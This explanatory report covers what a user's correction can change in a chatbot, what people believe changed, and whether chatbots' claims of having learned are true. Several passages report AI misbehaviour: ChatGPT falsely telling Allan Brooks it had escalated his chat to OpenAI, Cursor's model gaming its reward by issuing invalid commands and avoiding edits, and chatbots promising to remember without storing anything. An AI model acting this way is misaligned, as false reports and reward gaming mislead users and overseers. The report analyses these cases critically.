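# Showing people whether and how an AI changed after their feedback

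## What can a correction change in an AI system?

In the study of AI systems, feedback is anything a person gives a system to change its behaviour, such as a rating, a demonstration or an instruction. A correction is feedback that marks an output as wrong and often supplies the right one. People who use chatbots constantly write corrections, mostly in passing, and the chatbot usually replies with something like "Got it, I'll do that from now on". This reply can look the same whether the system has hardly changed or has changed a lot, whether the change lasts ten minutes or is permanent, and whether it affects one user or everyone.

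Suppose an engineer asks an assistant for an inspection report on a bridge, finds a span of 400 feet in it, and writes back: use metric units in all reports. The assistant produces a new version with 122 metres. What else the sentence altered depends on how the product works. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece. Inside the model are its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output for any given input. Researchers call the rule by which a system picks its action in each situation its policy. For a chatbot, the situation is the text in front of the model and the action is the reply. Roughly,

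reply = π_w(m, c)

where π is the policy, w the weights, c the conversation so far, and m any notes that the product kept from earlier and adds to the text before the model runs. Companies call these notes memory. The engineer's correction can alter c, m or w, or leave no lasting mark on any of them. A change to c or m gives the same rule a different input. Only training, which changes w, alters the rule itself.

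### Four routes for one sentence

The correction always enters the current conversation. *Training is not the same as chatting* (Willison, 2024) describes a language model as a stateless function whose input is everything both sides have written in the chat plus the new message, so a new chat starts from nothing. The assistant switches to metres because the instruction is still part of the text it works from. This is called in-context learning, and MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* reports that what a model learns this way disappears before the next conversation. The correction can be lost sooner, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a chat exceeds that limit, the earliest parts drop out, so the units may change back to feet late in a long session. The change affects one user in one chat, and that user can check it by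 asking for another report. This doesn't show the engineer whether the assistant will still use metres next month, since the second report would be in metres whether or not the correction had any effect beyond this chat.

A second possibility is that the preference is saved in writing. The user can do this by hand, in ChatGPT's custom instructions or in an instruction file that a coding assistant reads at the start of each task. Some agents revise their own instructions, which Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists alongside memory and new weights as a mechanism for lasting change. The product can also write the note itself, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's way of doing this has changed. Saved memories, launched in April 2024, recorded notes during the chat and relied on strong cues such as an explicit request to remember. In April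 2025 the company added a background process that builds a picture of the user from past chats, and in June 2026 it began rolling out a memory system based on that process.

A stored note lasts until somebody deletes it or the background process revises it. It normally affects one user, though a shared instruction file affects everyone on the project. Riemer and Peter (2025) point out in *AI doesn't really 'learn'* that the note does not correct the model for other people, because the product keeps the information in a separate database and inserts it into the prompt.

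Memory shows users more than the other routes that outlast the chat, but it still gives them only a partial view. Willison observed that in 2024 ChatGPT showed a visible sign whenever it added to its memory. A background process stores a correction some time after the user makes it. Users can now open a summary of what the system remembers, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may leave out details and that the list of sources under a reply may not show every factor behind it. An engineer who finds no line about metric units in the summary therefore can't be sure that ChatGPT has no such note. Even if the line is there, ChatGPT may not use metres. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own score for adherence to remembered preferences as 71.3% in 2026, up from 55.3% the year before.

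The third way a correction can change the system is through fine-tuning, in which the developer trains an existing model further and changes its weights. The company gathers conversations and ratings, trains a new version on some of them, tests it and releases it. If the engineer's correction contributes, its effect reaches everyone who uses that version and lasts until later training overwrites it. The engineer cannot delete that effect, and the developer may not be able to either. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), anyone can remove a retrieved document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a pattern from the weights.

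Whether a correction can be used for training depends on the account and on which button the user pressed. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out. Even then, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down makes the entire conversation available for training. OpenAI doesn't train on business accounts by default. Under Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company trains on consumer chats if the user allows it, and in some other cases, such as when a chat is flagged for safety review. It keeps a conversation rated with a thumb for up to five years and separates it from the user's ID before using it. A second article with the same title covers Anthropic's commercial products, where the company doesn't train on chats unless the customer sends feedback or otherwise opts in. A typed correction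 therefore reaches the model immediately, while pressing thumbs-down makes the chat available for later training. Separating a rating from the user's ID protects privacy, but it also makes it harder to tell that person what became of the rating.

The user can see very little of this. Months later a new version may default to metres, and the engineer cannot tell whose corrections, if anyone's, caused the change. Interface design has mostly been limited to collecting feedback. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) divides feedback interfaces into five stages, from sampling a model's outputs to recording a person's judgement of them. It leaves the update itself to those who train the model, and none of the five stages shows the person what the update did.

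Finally, the correction may have no lasting effect. If the engineer works in a temporary chat, or on a business account with memory switched off, the instruction is lost when the conversation ends. Even when a developer has the chat, the model may learn nothing from it in training. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, built an experimental system that explicitly decides what to learn from feedback. It splits each user message into single points and compares each point with the original request. If every reply that fully satisfies the request must have the property that the point demands, the point is a "Fix", and the system trains it into the model's default behaviour. If only some of those replies have the property, the point is a "Spec", a refinement to apply under the right conditions. A point that gives no reliable direction is "Null", and the system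 learns nothing from it. The metric correction would be a Fix if the engineer had originally asked for a report to a metric standard. If the request was only for "a report on the bridge", feet were a valid choice and the correction is a Spec.

Both models that Li and colleagues tested labelled about 38% of the points in feedback from real conversations as Null. Because the models did the labelling themselves, the figure partly reflects the models. But a separate count supports the same conclusion. Fully usable feedback appeared in 50.4% of the real tasks, compared with 97.0% of tasks where another AI played the user. Experiments with simulated users therefore probably overstate how much an AI can learn from an ordinary correction.

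From the user's chair, this last route is indistinguishable from fine-tuning for as long as the next version is unreleased.

### Products that retrain on live reactions

The large chatbots do not change their weights while people talk to them. In January 2026, the Oxford initiative described the standard cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, with updates released as separate versions. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* described frontier models the same way that March. At least one widely used product has shortened this cycle to hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model on what users do. Cursor uses reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts how it acts to earn a higher numerical reward. Each round collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from live use, turns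 users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the result. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor has reported a turnaround of 1.5 to 2 hours for its autocomplete model.

This is a faster version of the third route. The weights do not change during any one exchange, and Jackson and colleagues note that the reward signal is noisy enough to need large batches, so a single programmer's complaint is unlikely to have a noticeable effect by itself. If models were trained for smaller groups, each person's feedback would have more effect on the model they use. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of the company Engram describe training separate models for individual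 teams using adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a shared model.

### Whether it changed, what it learned, how far it spread

The route shows where a change could be, but not whether anything changed, whether it changed as the user intended, or how far the change reaches. To check whether anything changed, the engineer can open a new chat and ask for another report, ideally several times, since the same model can answer the same request differently.

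The second is harder, because training on a correction can teach the wrong thing. One example is a 2026 result called negation neglect. As the news site AI Directory reports it, the researchers made up six false claims, among them that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and had AI systems write many realistic documents repeating them. Models fine-tuned on these documents became much more likely to treat the claims as true. The researchers then added notices that everything in the document was false, and sentence-by-sentence instructions not to accept the claim that followed. Models trained on these versions still repeated the claims most of the time. Adding corrections to the text helped somewhat, and putting the negation inside the claim, so that the sentence said Sheeran did not win, helped a lot. In a related test on documents about harmful behaviour, models showed that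 behaviour at similar rates whether the text encouraged it or warned against it.

In the bridge example, training a model on a chat that contains "400 feet" followed by "that's wrong" could teach it the 400-foot figure. This is an inference from the experiment, which trained on invented documents as plain text. The result applies most directly to corrections that a developer uses for training in the same way. Training that rewards one reply over another uses the correction differently.

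Reward-based training can also teach a model the wrong lesson, and Jackson and colleagues report two cases from Cursor. Their pipeline at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Users had been signalling that they disliked bad edits, but the model learned to make fewer edits, and the team had to change the reward to stop the decline.

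Researchers who edit single facts in a model have standard measures of how far an edit reaches. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) uses three: reliability (the model gives the new answer to the edited question), generality (it also gives the new answer to equivalent questions) and locality (its answers to unrelated questions stay the same). *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) adds tests of whether facts that follow logically from the edit change with it. For the engineer, the bridge report is the corrected case and next month's tunnel report is a similar one. The load table should switch from pounds to kilograms, because that follows from the correction. An email about the weather to a relative in Ohio is unrelated and should stay in Fahrenheit.

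Requests just outside a correction's scope show whether a model applies it too broadly. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied instructions such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" and found that placing the instruction in the prompt made models apply it where it did not belong. That matters for memory, which works by placing notes in the prompt. With the existing methods they compared, the better a model followed the feedback where it applied, the more its behaviour shifted where it did not. They then trained models on requests the feedback covers, unrelated requests, and "near-scope" requests, which resemble the first kind but should be left alone. This cut the misapplication by 30% while the model followed the feedback about as well as before. For the engineer, a near-scope case would be a passage quoted from an American building code, where measurements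 must stay in feet.

Li and colleagues' system has a second component that decides whether a draft still needs a refinement. When they trained this component without examples where the right decision was to leave the draft alone, accuracy on a test of instruction-following fell from 69.7% to 57.6%.

### What the user believes

The engineer acts on a mental model of the assistant, a picture of how it works and what it will do next. The engineer's belief about what the correction did can be right in two ways and wrong in two.

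| | The system changed | The system did not change |
|---|---|---|
| **The user believes it changed** | Correct belief | **Imagined update**: the user stops checking for an error that is still there |
| **The user believes it did not change** | **Unnoticed update**: the change acts where the user does not expect it | Correct belief |

Willison had heard from people who spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT, mistakenly believing that this would train it. Someone who had opted out of training and forgotten about it could also set off an update without noticing, by pressing thumbs-down on a bad answer.

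Both errors disturb calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. People who imagine an update trust the system too much. People who miss a real update may trust it too little if the assistant has improved, or too much if the update now causes mistakes. For example, the assistant may follow a forgotten note to use metres when writing a report for an American client who needs feet.

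The table works only if "changed" specifies where the change applies and for how long. The engineer may be right about whether the system changed in this chat but wrong about next month's chat and about a colleague's reports, and so belong in different cells at the same time. The top left cell can also include users who are right that the system changed but wrong about what it learned.

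## What do people think happened after they corrected an AI?

Researchers can test whether people imagine an update by letting them correct a system that they know has not changed, then asking what they think it did or will do next. The experiments that do this use classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) or imitations of them. There is less evidence on chatbots, and it comes mostly from interviews and chat logs, where nobody controlled what the system did with a correction.

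### Expecting a fix from an email sorter

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, asked people to imagine they had to sort their boss's inbox. A classifier labelled each email as being about hockey or baseball, and the participants judged whether the tool was worth adopting. There were two experiments with 180 people each, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks.

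The first experiment used a poor classifier, which was trained on only 16 emails and labelled 76.5% of the test emails correctly. Each participant reviewed 20 emails, five of which the classifier had labelled wrongly. For half the participants, the interface explained each label by highlighting the three words in the email whose probability differed most between the two sports. The researchers also varied the feedback participants could give. Some gave none, some confirmed or corrected each label, and others named three words the classifier should rely on and the sport each word indicated. Each of the six combinations of explanation and feedback had about 30 participants.

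The classifier never used this feedback. A reminder with every email told participants that it was not using their feedback yet, and the researchers promised that it would once participants had finished all 20 emails. Participants then rated how well the classifier would do on a new set of emails, from much worse to much better, and predicted its label for four particular emails, including one they had already seen it get wrong.

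Of the 118 people who had given feedback, 82% predicted that the classifier would now label that email correctly, compared with 53% of the 60 people who had given none.

| Share expecting the known error to be gone | No feedback | Corrected labels | Suggested words |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 63% | 80% | 90% |
| **Highlighted words** | 43% | 86% | 73% |

The 82% had good reason for their belief. Smith-Renner and colleagues had told them an update was coming, and when the researchers applied the feedback after the study, accuracy rose by 7.1 percentage points with the corrected labels and by 9.7 with the suggested words. Participants assumed that an update would help. That isn't always a safe assumption, but here they were wrong only because the researchers withheld the update.

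The 53% had no such grounds. When asked to explain their ratings, 17 of the 60 people wrote that the classifier would learn from its mistakes or voiced a similar misconception, such as "these programs get better as they function and learn algorithms". Only eight (13%) wrote that the classifier had nothing to learn from. Others may have understood this without giving it as their reason.

The prediction task probably overstates the belief somewhat. The interface no longer showed the classifier's earlier answers, so a participant who forgot the mistake and picked the right sport would count as expecting a fix. The rating scale avoids this problem and gives a slightly lower figure: 47% of the people who gave no feedback expected better performance on new emails, compared with 59% of those who corrected labels and 76% of those who suggested words. Everyone, including the no-feedback group, also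 told the researchers the right label for each email. The instructions kept these answers separate from the classifier, but some participants may have suspected that it received them and expected it to improve as a result.

The highlighted words that served as explanations had no significant effect on how much people expected the AI to improve. (A significant difference is one that chance alone would rarely produce.) Smith-Renner and colleagues had predicted that explanations would raise expectations, because people assume that someone who can explain a mistake will learn from it. Among people who gave no feedback, those who saw an explanation were less likely to expect the fix, but the difference was only about six people.

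The second experiment repeated the first with a better classifier, trained on 200 emails and 94.4% accurate. The classifier made two mistakes in the 20 emails. People still expected improvement, and 19% described the system as learning by itself. One wrote that it learned with each new experience "as the machine gains consciousness". People who suggested words expected more improvement than those who corrected labels. The label correctors expected no more improvement than people who had given no feedback. Several label correctors called their feedback inadequate because they had told the classifier that it was wrong but not why.

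The good classifier had little left to learn, and applying the feedback afterwards raised its accuracy by only 0.7 points for labels and 1.4 for words. Yet people's average expectation of improvement was 5.0 out of 7, close to the 5.2 for the poor classifier. The scale is too vague to convert into percentage points, but people do not seem to have adjusted their expectations much to how far the system could still improve.

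The participants were American crowd workers who spent about 23 minutes on a toy problem, and roughly a third of them reported no knowledge of machine learning. Their answers show that many lay people expect a program to correct itself without prompting. The share who expect this could be quite different among people who have used one product for months and watched it repeat the same error.

### Seeing change in a system that stood still

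*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) studied how people thought a system's accuracy had changed, rather than how they expected it to change. The researchers showed 153 crowd workers three rounds of 30 photographs with boxes supposedly drawn around human faces by a system. They had placed the boxes themselves and planted mistakes in 18 of the 90 photographs. Accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90% over the rounds for some participants, and for others it fell from 90% to 80% to 70% or stayed at 80%.

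About half the participants fixed the mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told them the system would use these corrections to update between rounds, and added a 45-second pause to make this believable. The others only marked each photograph as right or wrong, and the researchers told them their answers would go to the research team at the end.

People who fixed the boxes rated the system as less accurate and trusted it less, regardless of how its accuracy changed. Participants could tell a system that improved from one that got worse, and fixing boxes did not significantly affect that judgement. Among those who fixed boxes, people who saw accuracy rise agreed more strongly that the system had used their input correctly than people who saw it stay level. The researchers had scripted that rise in advance, so these participants were crediting their corrections with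 an improvement that would have happened anyway. A chatbot user could easily do the same when a new version happens to arrive in the week after a complaint.

In that design, everyone who fixed boxes also heard that the system was updating, so either the fixing or the news of an update could have lowered their opinion of it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated the two in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. In the first of their three experiments, the face system stayed at 80%. Some participants fixed boxes, and others only marked photographs as right or wrong. In each group, only some heard that the system was updating.

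The analysis covered 107 people. The researchers reused their 2020 data for two of the four combinations and recruited new participants for the other two. Each main comparison has one old group and one new group on each side, so a general difference between the two waves of recruits would largely cancel out.

Telling people that the system had updated made no significant difference to perceived accuracy, perceived change or trust. The message may not have fully convinced them. People who were told about updates averaged 4.71 on a seven-point scale when asked whether the system correctly used their feedback, not far above the midpoint. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect, because it had about 27 people in each combination of conditions.

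Participants in every group thought the system was getting worse. Their estimates of its accuracy were lower after the third round than after the first, and those who fixed boxes described the change more negatively.

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that giving feedback in a task with objectively correct answers lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, whether or not the system improved. That claim describes the 2020 experiment. The expanded version had no condition in which accuracy improved, and it found a significant effect of feedback type on perceived change, but not on trust or perceived accuracy. The test statistic was 3.95 for perceived change and 3.71 for perceived accuracy, and the usual cut-off for a sample of this size is about 3.93. Both results are so close to the cut-off that they deserve much the same weight. They are weak evidence that fixing boxes makes people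 think somewhat less of a system, and the effect on perceived change accounts for only about 4% of the variation in people's answers.

The other two experiments used passages from history and computer science textbooks, and this time a real classifier, which the researchers had deliberately damaged. They trained it on only the first 70% of each book and reversed what it had learned about three words, so that "hardware", for example, counted as a sign of history. For each passage, it displayed a label and the five words that had contributed most to it. One group of participants gave no feedback and heard only that they were doing quality control. A second group corrected labels, and a third also edited the list of five words. The researchers told both of these groups that the system was updating between rounds, but it never did, and its accuracy was 80% in every round.

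All three groups thought the AI was improving. In the second experiment, 144 crowd workers read the passages in a fixed order, and their estimates of the AI's accuracy rose after every round. To check that the order had not produced this result by chance, Honeycutt and colleagues rotated it in the third experiment, which used 94 computing students. The students' estimates also rose between the first round and the last, and the researchers conclude that the order did not cause the rise. But the students' rise was much smaller, with an effect size of 0.045 compared with 0.166 in the second experiment, so the fixed order may have contributed. The change of participants could also explain some of the difference.

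| Experiment | People | What differed between participants | Perceived change over three rounds | Effect of giving fuller feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2020 | 153 | Fixing boxes and hearing about updates, always together; real accuracy | Followed the real change | Lower perceived accuracy and trust |
| Faces, 2026 | 107 | Fixing boxes and hearing about updates, varied separately | Worse | More negative view of the change |
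| Textbooks, fixed order | 144 | Amount of feedback, together with hearing about updates | Better | None found |
| Textbooks, rotated order | 94 | Amount of feedback, together with hearing about updates | Better | None found |

In both textbook experiments, the people who gave no feedback perceived as much improvement as everyone else. They had no reason to think that the system was learning, so something else must have led them to believe it was improving.

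### Memorable mistakes, matters of opinion, or habit

Honeycutt and colleagues explain the face results by suggesting that participants may remember the AI's mistakes better when they have to redraw boxes, because they spend longer on those photographs than on ones that need no work. The 2026 face experiment partly fits this explanation, since fixing boxes had some effect and hearing about updates had none. But the researchers never tested what participants remembered, and they acknowledged in 2020 that people may have found the extra work a nuisance. The two experiments also found effects on different measures. In 2020 fixing boxes lowered perceived accuracy and trust but did not affect perceived change, while in 2026 the only significant effect was on perceived change. If memorable mistakes were the cause, one would expect effects on the same measures both times, unless the second sample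 was too small to show them.

Honeycutt and colleagues propose that the contrast between faces and textbooks depends on whether a correction has one right answer. A box either contains a face or it doesn't, so people fixing one may feel they are cleaning up after a faulty machine. Choosing the five words that best identify a history passage is partly a matter of opinion, so people may feel more like they are teaching the system to think as they do.

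The experiments do not isolate this difference. The researchers concede that they never varied subjectivity directly, and that the textbook system gave reasons for its labels while the face system gave none. The textbook rounds were also half as long. The no-feedback group saw the improvement without choosing any words, so giving subjective feedback can't have produced it. The researchers also suggest that participants gradually came to accept the system's reasoning. This explanation could still hold, because everyone saw and rated the five words. In the third experiment, people rated those words as more relevant in the last round than in the first. A direct test would use a single task, with or without explanations, and vary only whether the corrections have one right answer.

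Suggesting words for a classifier, as people did with the hockey and baseball emails, is the kind of feedback that Honeycutt and colleagues call subjective. People who suggested words to the poor classifier rated it as less accurate than people who gave no feedback did. This fits the idea about memorable mistakes and counts against the idea that subjective feedback protects a system's reputation. Yet the same people trusted the classifier more than those who could give no feedback, the reverse of what happened with faces, so neither explanation accounts for both results.

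People may simply get used to a system and mistake their own growing ease for its progress. Two studies of language models suggest this. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants rated a chatbot as slightly more competent with each session, and the ratings rose just as much when the chatbot did not personalise its replies. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), participants' performance on the tasks did not predict how their impression of the model changed. Those who finished the study feeling more capable did come to rate the model more favourably, but this is a correlation and the cause could run the other way. Familiarity might explain the textbook results, but it can't explain the results with faces, where people had just as many rounds to get used to the system and decided that it was getting worse.

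### Chatbots, where the correction seems to work

Unlike all these systems, a chatbot usually does change its next reply after a correction, but the user has to guess what else the correction changes. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) reports interviews with 19 ChatGPT users, held before the product had a memory. Eight thought the company used their input to judge how good the replies were. Ten thought it could become training data, and two of these ten believed ChatGPT was training a personal model for them alone. One of the two had noticed the replies getting much better during a single conversation and concluded that the model was adapting to her. The other was reluctant to share her account, in case other people's messages spoiled the model's training.

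The woman who noticed the AI's replies improving was right, but she mistakenly thought the improvement would last beyond that chat.

Some people also misunderstand the memory feature that was added to ChatGPT. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27 and mostly students, about how ChatGPT remembers things. Two thought memory was a form of continued training, and one of them wondered whether the company relabelled old chats and "put it into its model for training". Two others believed that memory lasts only as long as one chat window. Another two came close to how the feature works, describing a summary or extracted points that the system stores separately. Several said they did not know, and one AI researcher had never used the feature.

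These beliefs lead to different mistakes. Someone who mistakes memory for training will think a correction reaches every user and can never be withdrawn, when it may be a note they could delete in seconds. Someone who thinks memory ends with the chat will miss an update that did happen. Zhang and colleagues report that people with this belief open a new chat to escape a bad instruction. That clears the conversation, but a stored note would still apply in the new one.

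The people who suspected training were partly right, since the same chat may contribute to both memory and training, but they treated the two as one process. Most people in the 2023 interviews could not have told them apart from their settings either, since 14 of the 19 did not know they could opt out of training.

Interviews like these show how people reason, but not how many hold each belief. Zhang and colleagues' participants also used chatbots other than ChatGPT, and the researchers noticed them mixing up different kinds of memory, so a few may have been describing another product correctly. Basic awareness of ChatGPT's memory may be growing. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in software development, found that 15 of 20 participants knew information could carry over between conversations, and 12 knew of features such as Memory or Temporary Chat.

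Chat logs cover far more people. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, searched WildChat, a public archive of conversations with a free chatbot from 2023 and 2024. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's models and had no memory of earlier sessions. The researchers used language models to screen 11,429 English conversations containing Python code, cleaned the results, and read the 754 that remained. They found that 450 of these contained a request that assumed the chatbot could do something it could not.

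The most common mistaken belief, found in 221 conversations, was that the chatbot could open a web link or reach some other online source. Only eight conversations referred to an earlier session as if the chatbot could recall it. In one, the user wanted to continue with code that "you and i were working on earlier" and, when the chatbot seemed confused, objected, "no, i gave you the script already". Five users typed "clear" or something similar, apparently expecting to erase the conversation. The chatbot never told them that no such command existed, and all five continued in the same chat, where their earlier instructions could still affect the replies. Six other conversations are labeled "continuous training" because the users expected the chatbot to know the latest version of a software library. None of the study's eight categories covers the belief that a correction has taught the model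 something.

O'Brien and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds because the screening may have missed cases, and they stress that they are inferring beliefs from the wording of requests. A more basic problem is that logs can't easily reveal imagined updates. A user who believes that last week's correction worked has no reason to mention it or repeat the instruction, so the log of that conversation looks like any other.

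In the logs, people repeated a mistaken expectation more often when the chatbot was less likely to decline openly. When people asked for a picture or another output that wasn't text, the chatbot openly declined in 62.9% of the conversations, and no user, as identified by internet address, made the same mistake in a second conversation. When people expected it to read a link, it declined in only 25.3% and sometimes made up a summary of the page, and 18% of these users expected it to read a link again in another conversation. O'Brien and colleagues caution that people whose requests failed openly may have just stopped using the chatbot. Still, correcting a chatbot is more like asking it to read a link than asking for a picture, because nothing in its next reply shows that the change might end with that conversation.

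People who use the same system every day have more chances to see whether their corrections worked. In *PAIR* (2026), participants used a companion chatbot that tried to read their emotions and adapt to them. They rated its learning over time at 5.37 out of 7 on average, although its errors in judging how good or bad they felt did not decline significantly. The study was small and the result was not far from significance, so the chatbot may have improved a little. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), which reports the same interviews with 19 people, adds that participants judged whether a correction had worked by watching later replies. One had complained that the chatbot exaggerated emotions and then noticed it using "calmer" language more often. Another corrected it about an event from three days earlier, but it kept treating the event as current. Six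 of the 19 said that it had taken in their feedback. Nine described corrections that did not last, or said that they had eventually stopped correcting it. The average rating for learning could therefore be good even though users had noticed many corrections fail.

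## Is a chatbot telling the truth when it says it has learned?

A user who can't see what a correction changed still has the chatbot's reply as evidence. Suppose the engineer asks for metric units in all reports and the assistant answers, "Got it. I've changed the span to 122 metres and saved your preference, and I'll use metric units from now on." This reply contains four claims, and some can be true while others are false.

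| What the assistant claims | What would make it true | How the user could check |
|---|---|---|
| **It received the message** ("Got it") | The message is part of the text the model works from | Ask about a detail of the message |
| **It revised this answer** ("I've changed the span") | The new report differs from the old one in the way the user asked | Compare the two reports, including the parts that should have stayed the same |
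| **Something was stored** ("saved your preference") | The product wrote a note that outlasts the chat | Look for the note in the memory settings or in an export of the account's data |
| **Future behaviour will differ** ("from now on") | A note reaches later chats and the model follows it, or training changes the weights | Ask for similar reports in several new chats, and again some weeks later |

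The engineer can check on the spot whether the chatbot received the feedback and whether it made the revision. Receipt is rarely in doubt in a chat, unless the chatbot says that someone outside the chat has also received the message. With a robot, people may mistake its gaze for acknowledgement. The claim about future behaviour is a prediction, so the engineer cannot prove it today. A promise limited to this conversation would be much safer.

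### Why a model can promise what the product won't do

A language model learns to write from human text, in which people who accept a correction often say they will remember it, and usually can. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings, and users probably prefer a promise to remember over a warning that the correction will disappear with the chat. A chatbot could therefore make a false promise to remember without any intention to deceive. This explanation is an inference from how developers build chatbots, not the result of an experiment on promises.

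A chatbot can also say it has saved something without saving it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how ChatGPT's saved memories worked. To store a note, the model had to send the text to a tool (a separate program that the model can call) named "bio", which returned the message "model set context updated". Nothing forces the model to call the tool before writing "I'll remember that", and it can store a note without mentioning it.

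The model may also lack the facts it needs to answer correctly. It has the user's settings for memory and training only if the developer includes them in its input. Otherwise it produces a plausible answer, which can change from one chat to the next.

### The report that ChatGPT never sent

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, spent 21 days talking with ChatGPT, which persuaded him that he had made a mathematical discovery. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI in late 2024, obtained the transcript and published his analysis that October. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* describes the transcript as longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined.

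Near the end, Brooks began to see that the discovery was false and wanted to report the conversation so that OpenAI could fix ChatGPT's behaviour for other users. ChatGPT replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI", according to Futurism. When Brooks asked for proof, it said the conversation had automatically triggered a critical alert inside the company's systems. Fortune (2025) reports that it told him repeatedly that it had flagged the conversation. Adler called these "a bunch of false promises". All Global News' *ChatGPT Delusions* reports that OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot submit incident reports.

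Brooks was right to ask for proof, but the model that made the claim also supplied the proof. Even a case number would have proved nothing, since the model could have made that up too. Only a confirmation from OpenAI, outside the chat, could have settled the matter. OpenAI accepts such reports, but the user has to send them. Its help page on reporting content lists two ways to do so, an option on the message itself and a web form. Someone who believes the chatbot has already reported the problem has little reason to look for either.

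Brooks has since sued OpenAI. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) alleges that the company designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic", a claim not yet proven in court. Other users also take a chatbot's statements about OpenAI at face value. In *A Story of a Gullible User Who Tried to Contact OpenAI Staff*, a post on the company's forum, a user describes contacting OpenAI because ChatGPT had told them they had made a critical discovery about the system.

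### How often chatbots misstate their abilities

The largest count comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Most of the messages came from conversations with GPT-4o, the model Brooks had used. A language model labelled the messages for 28 features and marked 83,342 of the chatbots' messages as misrepresenting what the chatbot could do. On average, these made up 36.7% of the chatbot messages in a participant's logs, and all 19 participants had received at least five.

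The true share is probably lower. When the researchers checked a small sample by hand, they agreed with the model on only 5 of the 14 messages it had flagged. If that ratio held for all the flagged messages, the share would be about 13%, though 14 messages are far too few for a firm estimate. The three human judges all gave the same answer for only 12 of the 20 messages they checked for this label.

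Besides false promises about learning, the label covers other cases, such as when a chatbot claims to have a body, overstates its certainty, or promises to keep a secret. The researchers exclude claims too vague to test, such as a chatbot's announcement that it had received the user's "entire core download" and "anchored" it. Although that sounds like a claim to have stored something, nobody could say what would make it true.

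These 19 people don't represent ordinary users either. They volunteered because of the harm, many came from a support group, and the researchers left out logs that showed no signs of delusion. Brooks helped connect the team with participants, so the study isn't fully independent of his case. It shows that false claims about abilities recur in conversations that go badly wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often a chatbot falsely promises an engineer that it will use metres.

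One participant asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality and pasted it into many new conversations. The chatbot said the text caused "emergent behavior". A simpler explanation is that the model followed the text as it would any instruction. Another user complained that the chatbot sometimes claimed to have access to all of their material and sometimes denied it, and wrote, "I don't know what to believe with you anymore."

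Adler wants companies to stop chatbots from misleading people about what the chatbots can do, and so do Moore and colleagues. A developer could test some claims automatically. If a reply says that the product saved a preference or sent a report, the log of tool calls should contain a matching entry, and if it doesn't, the reply is false. A developer can't use the log this way to confirm a promise about next month.

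### Notices that report a real event

A product can also acknowledge feedback through its software instead of the model's reply. When the memory tool confirms that it has stored a note, the software can display a notice, like the one Willison saw in ChatGPT in 2024. The notice is good evidence that a note was stored because it depends on the storage event rather than the model's wording. It does not show whether the note is accurate or will affect later answers.

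To examine what these notes contained, Dash and colleagues obtained the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested copies of their data under European privacy law and donated them. Using the tool's confirmation messages, they found 2,050 memory entries belonging to 65 of the 80. Users had asked for 84 of these (4%), and ChatGPT had created the other 96% unprompted.

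That figure depends on how the researchers recognised a request. They searched the user's message for terms such as "remember", "note that", "store" and "save". "Use metric units in all reports" contains none of these, so a note recording it would count as unprompted, even though the engineer wanted the change to last. The 96% therefore includes an unknown number of notes that recorded standing instructions. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found a similar share, over 95%, among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched in several languages and allowed for misspellings, but they also relied on explicit memory phrases, so they would have missed the same kind of instruction.

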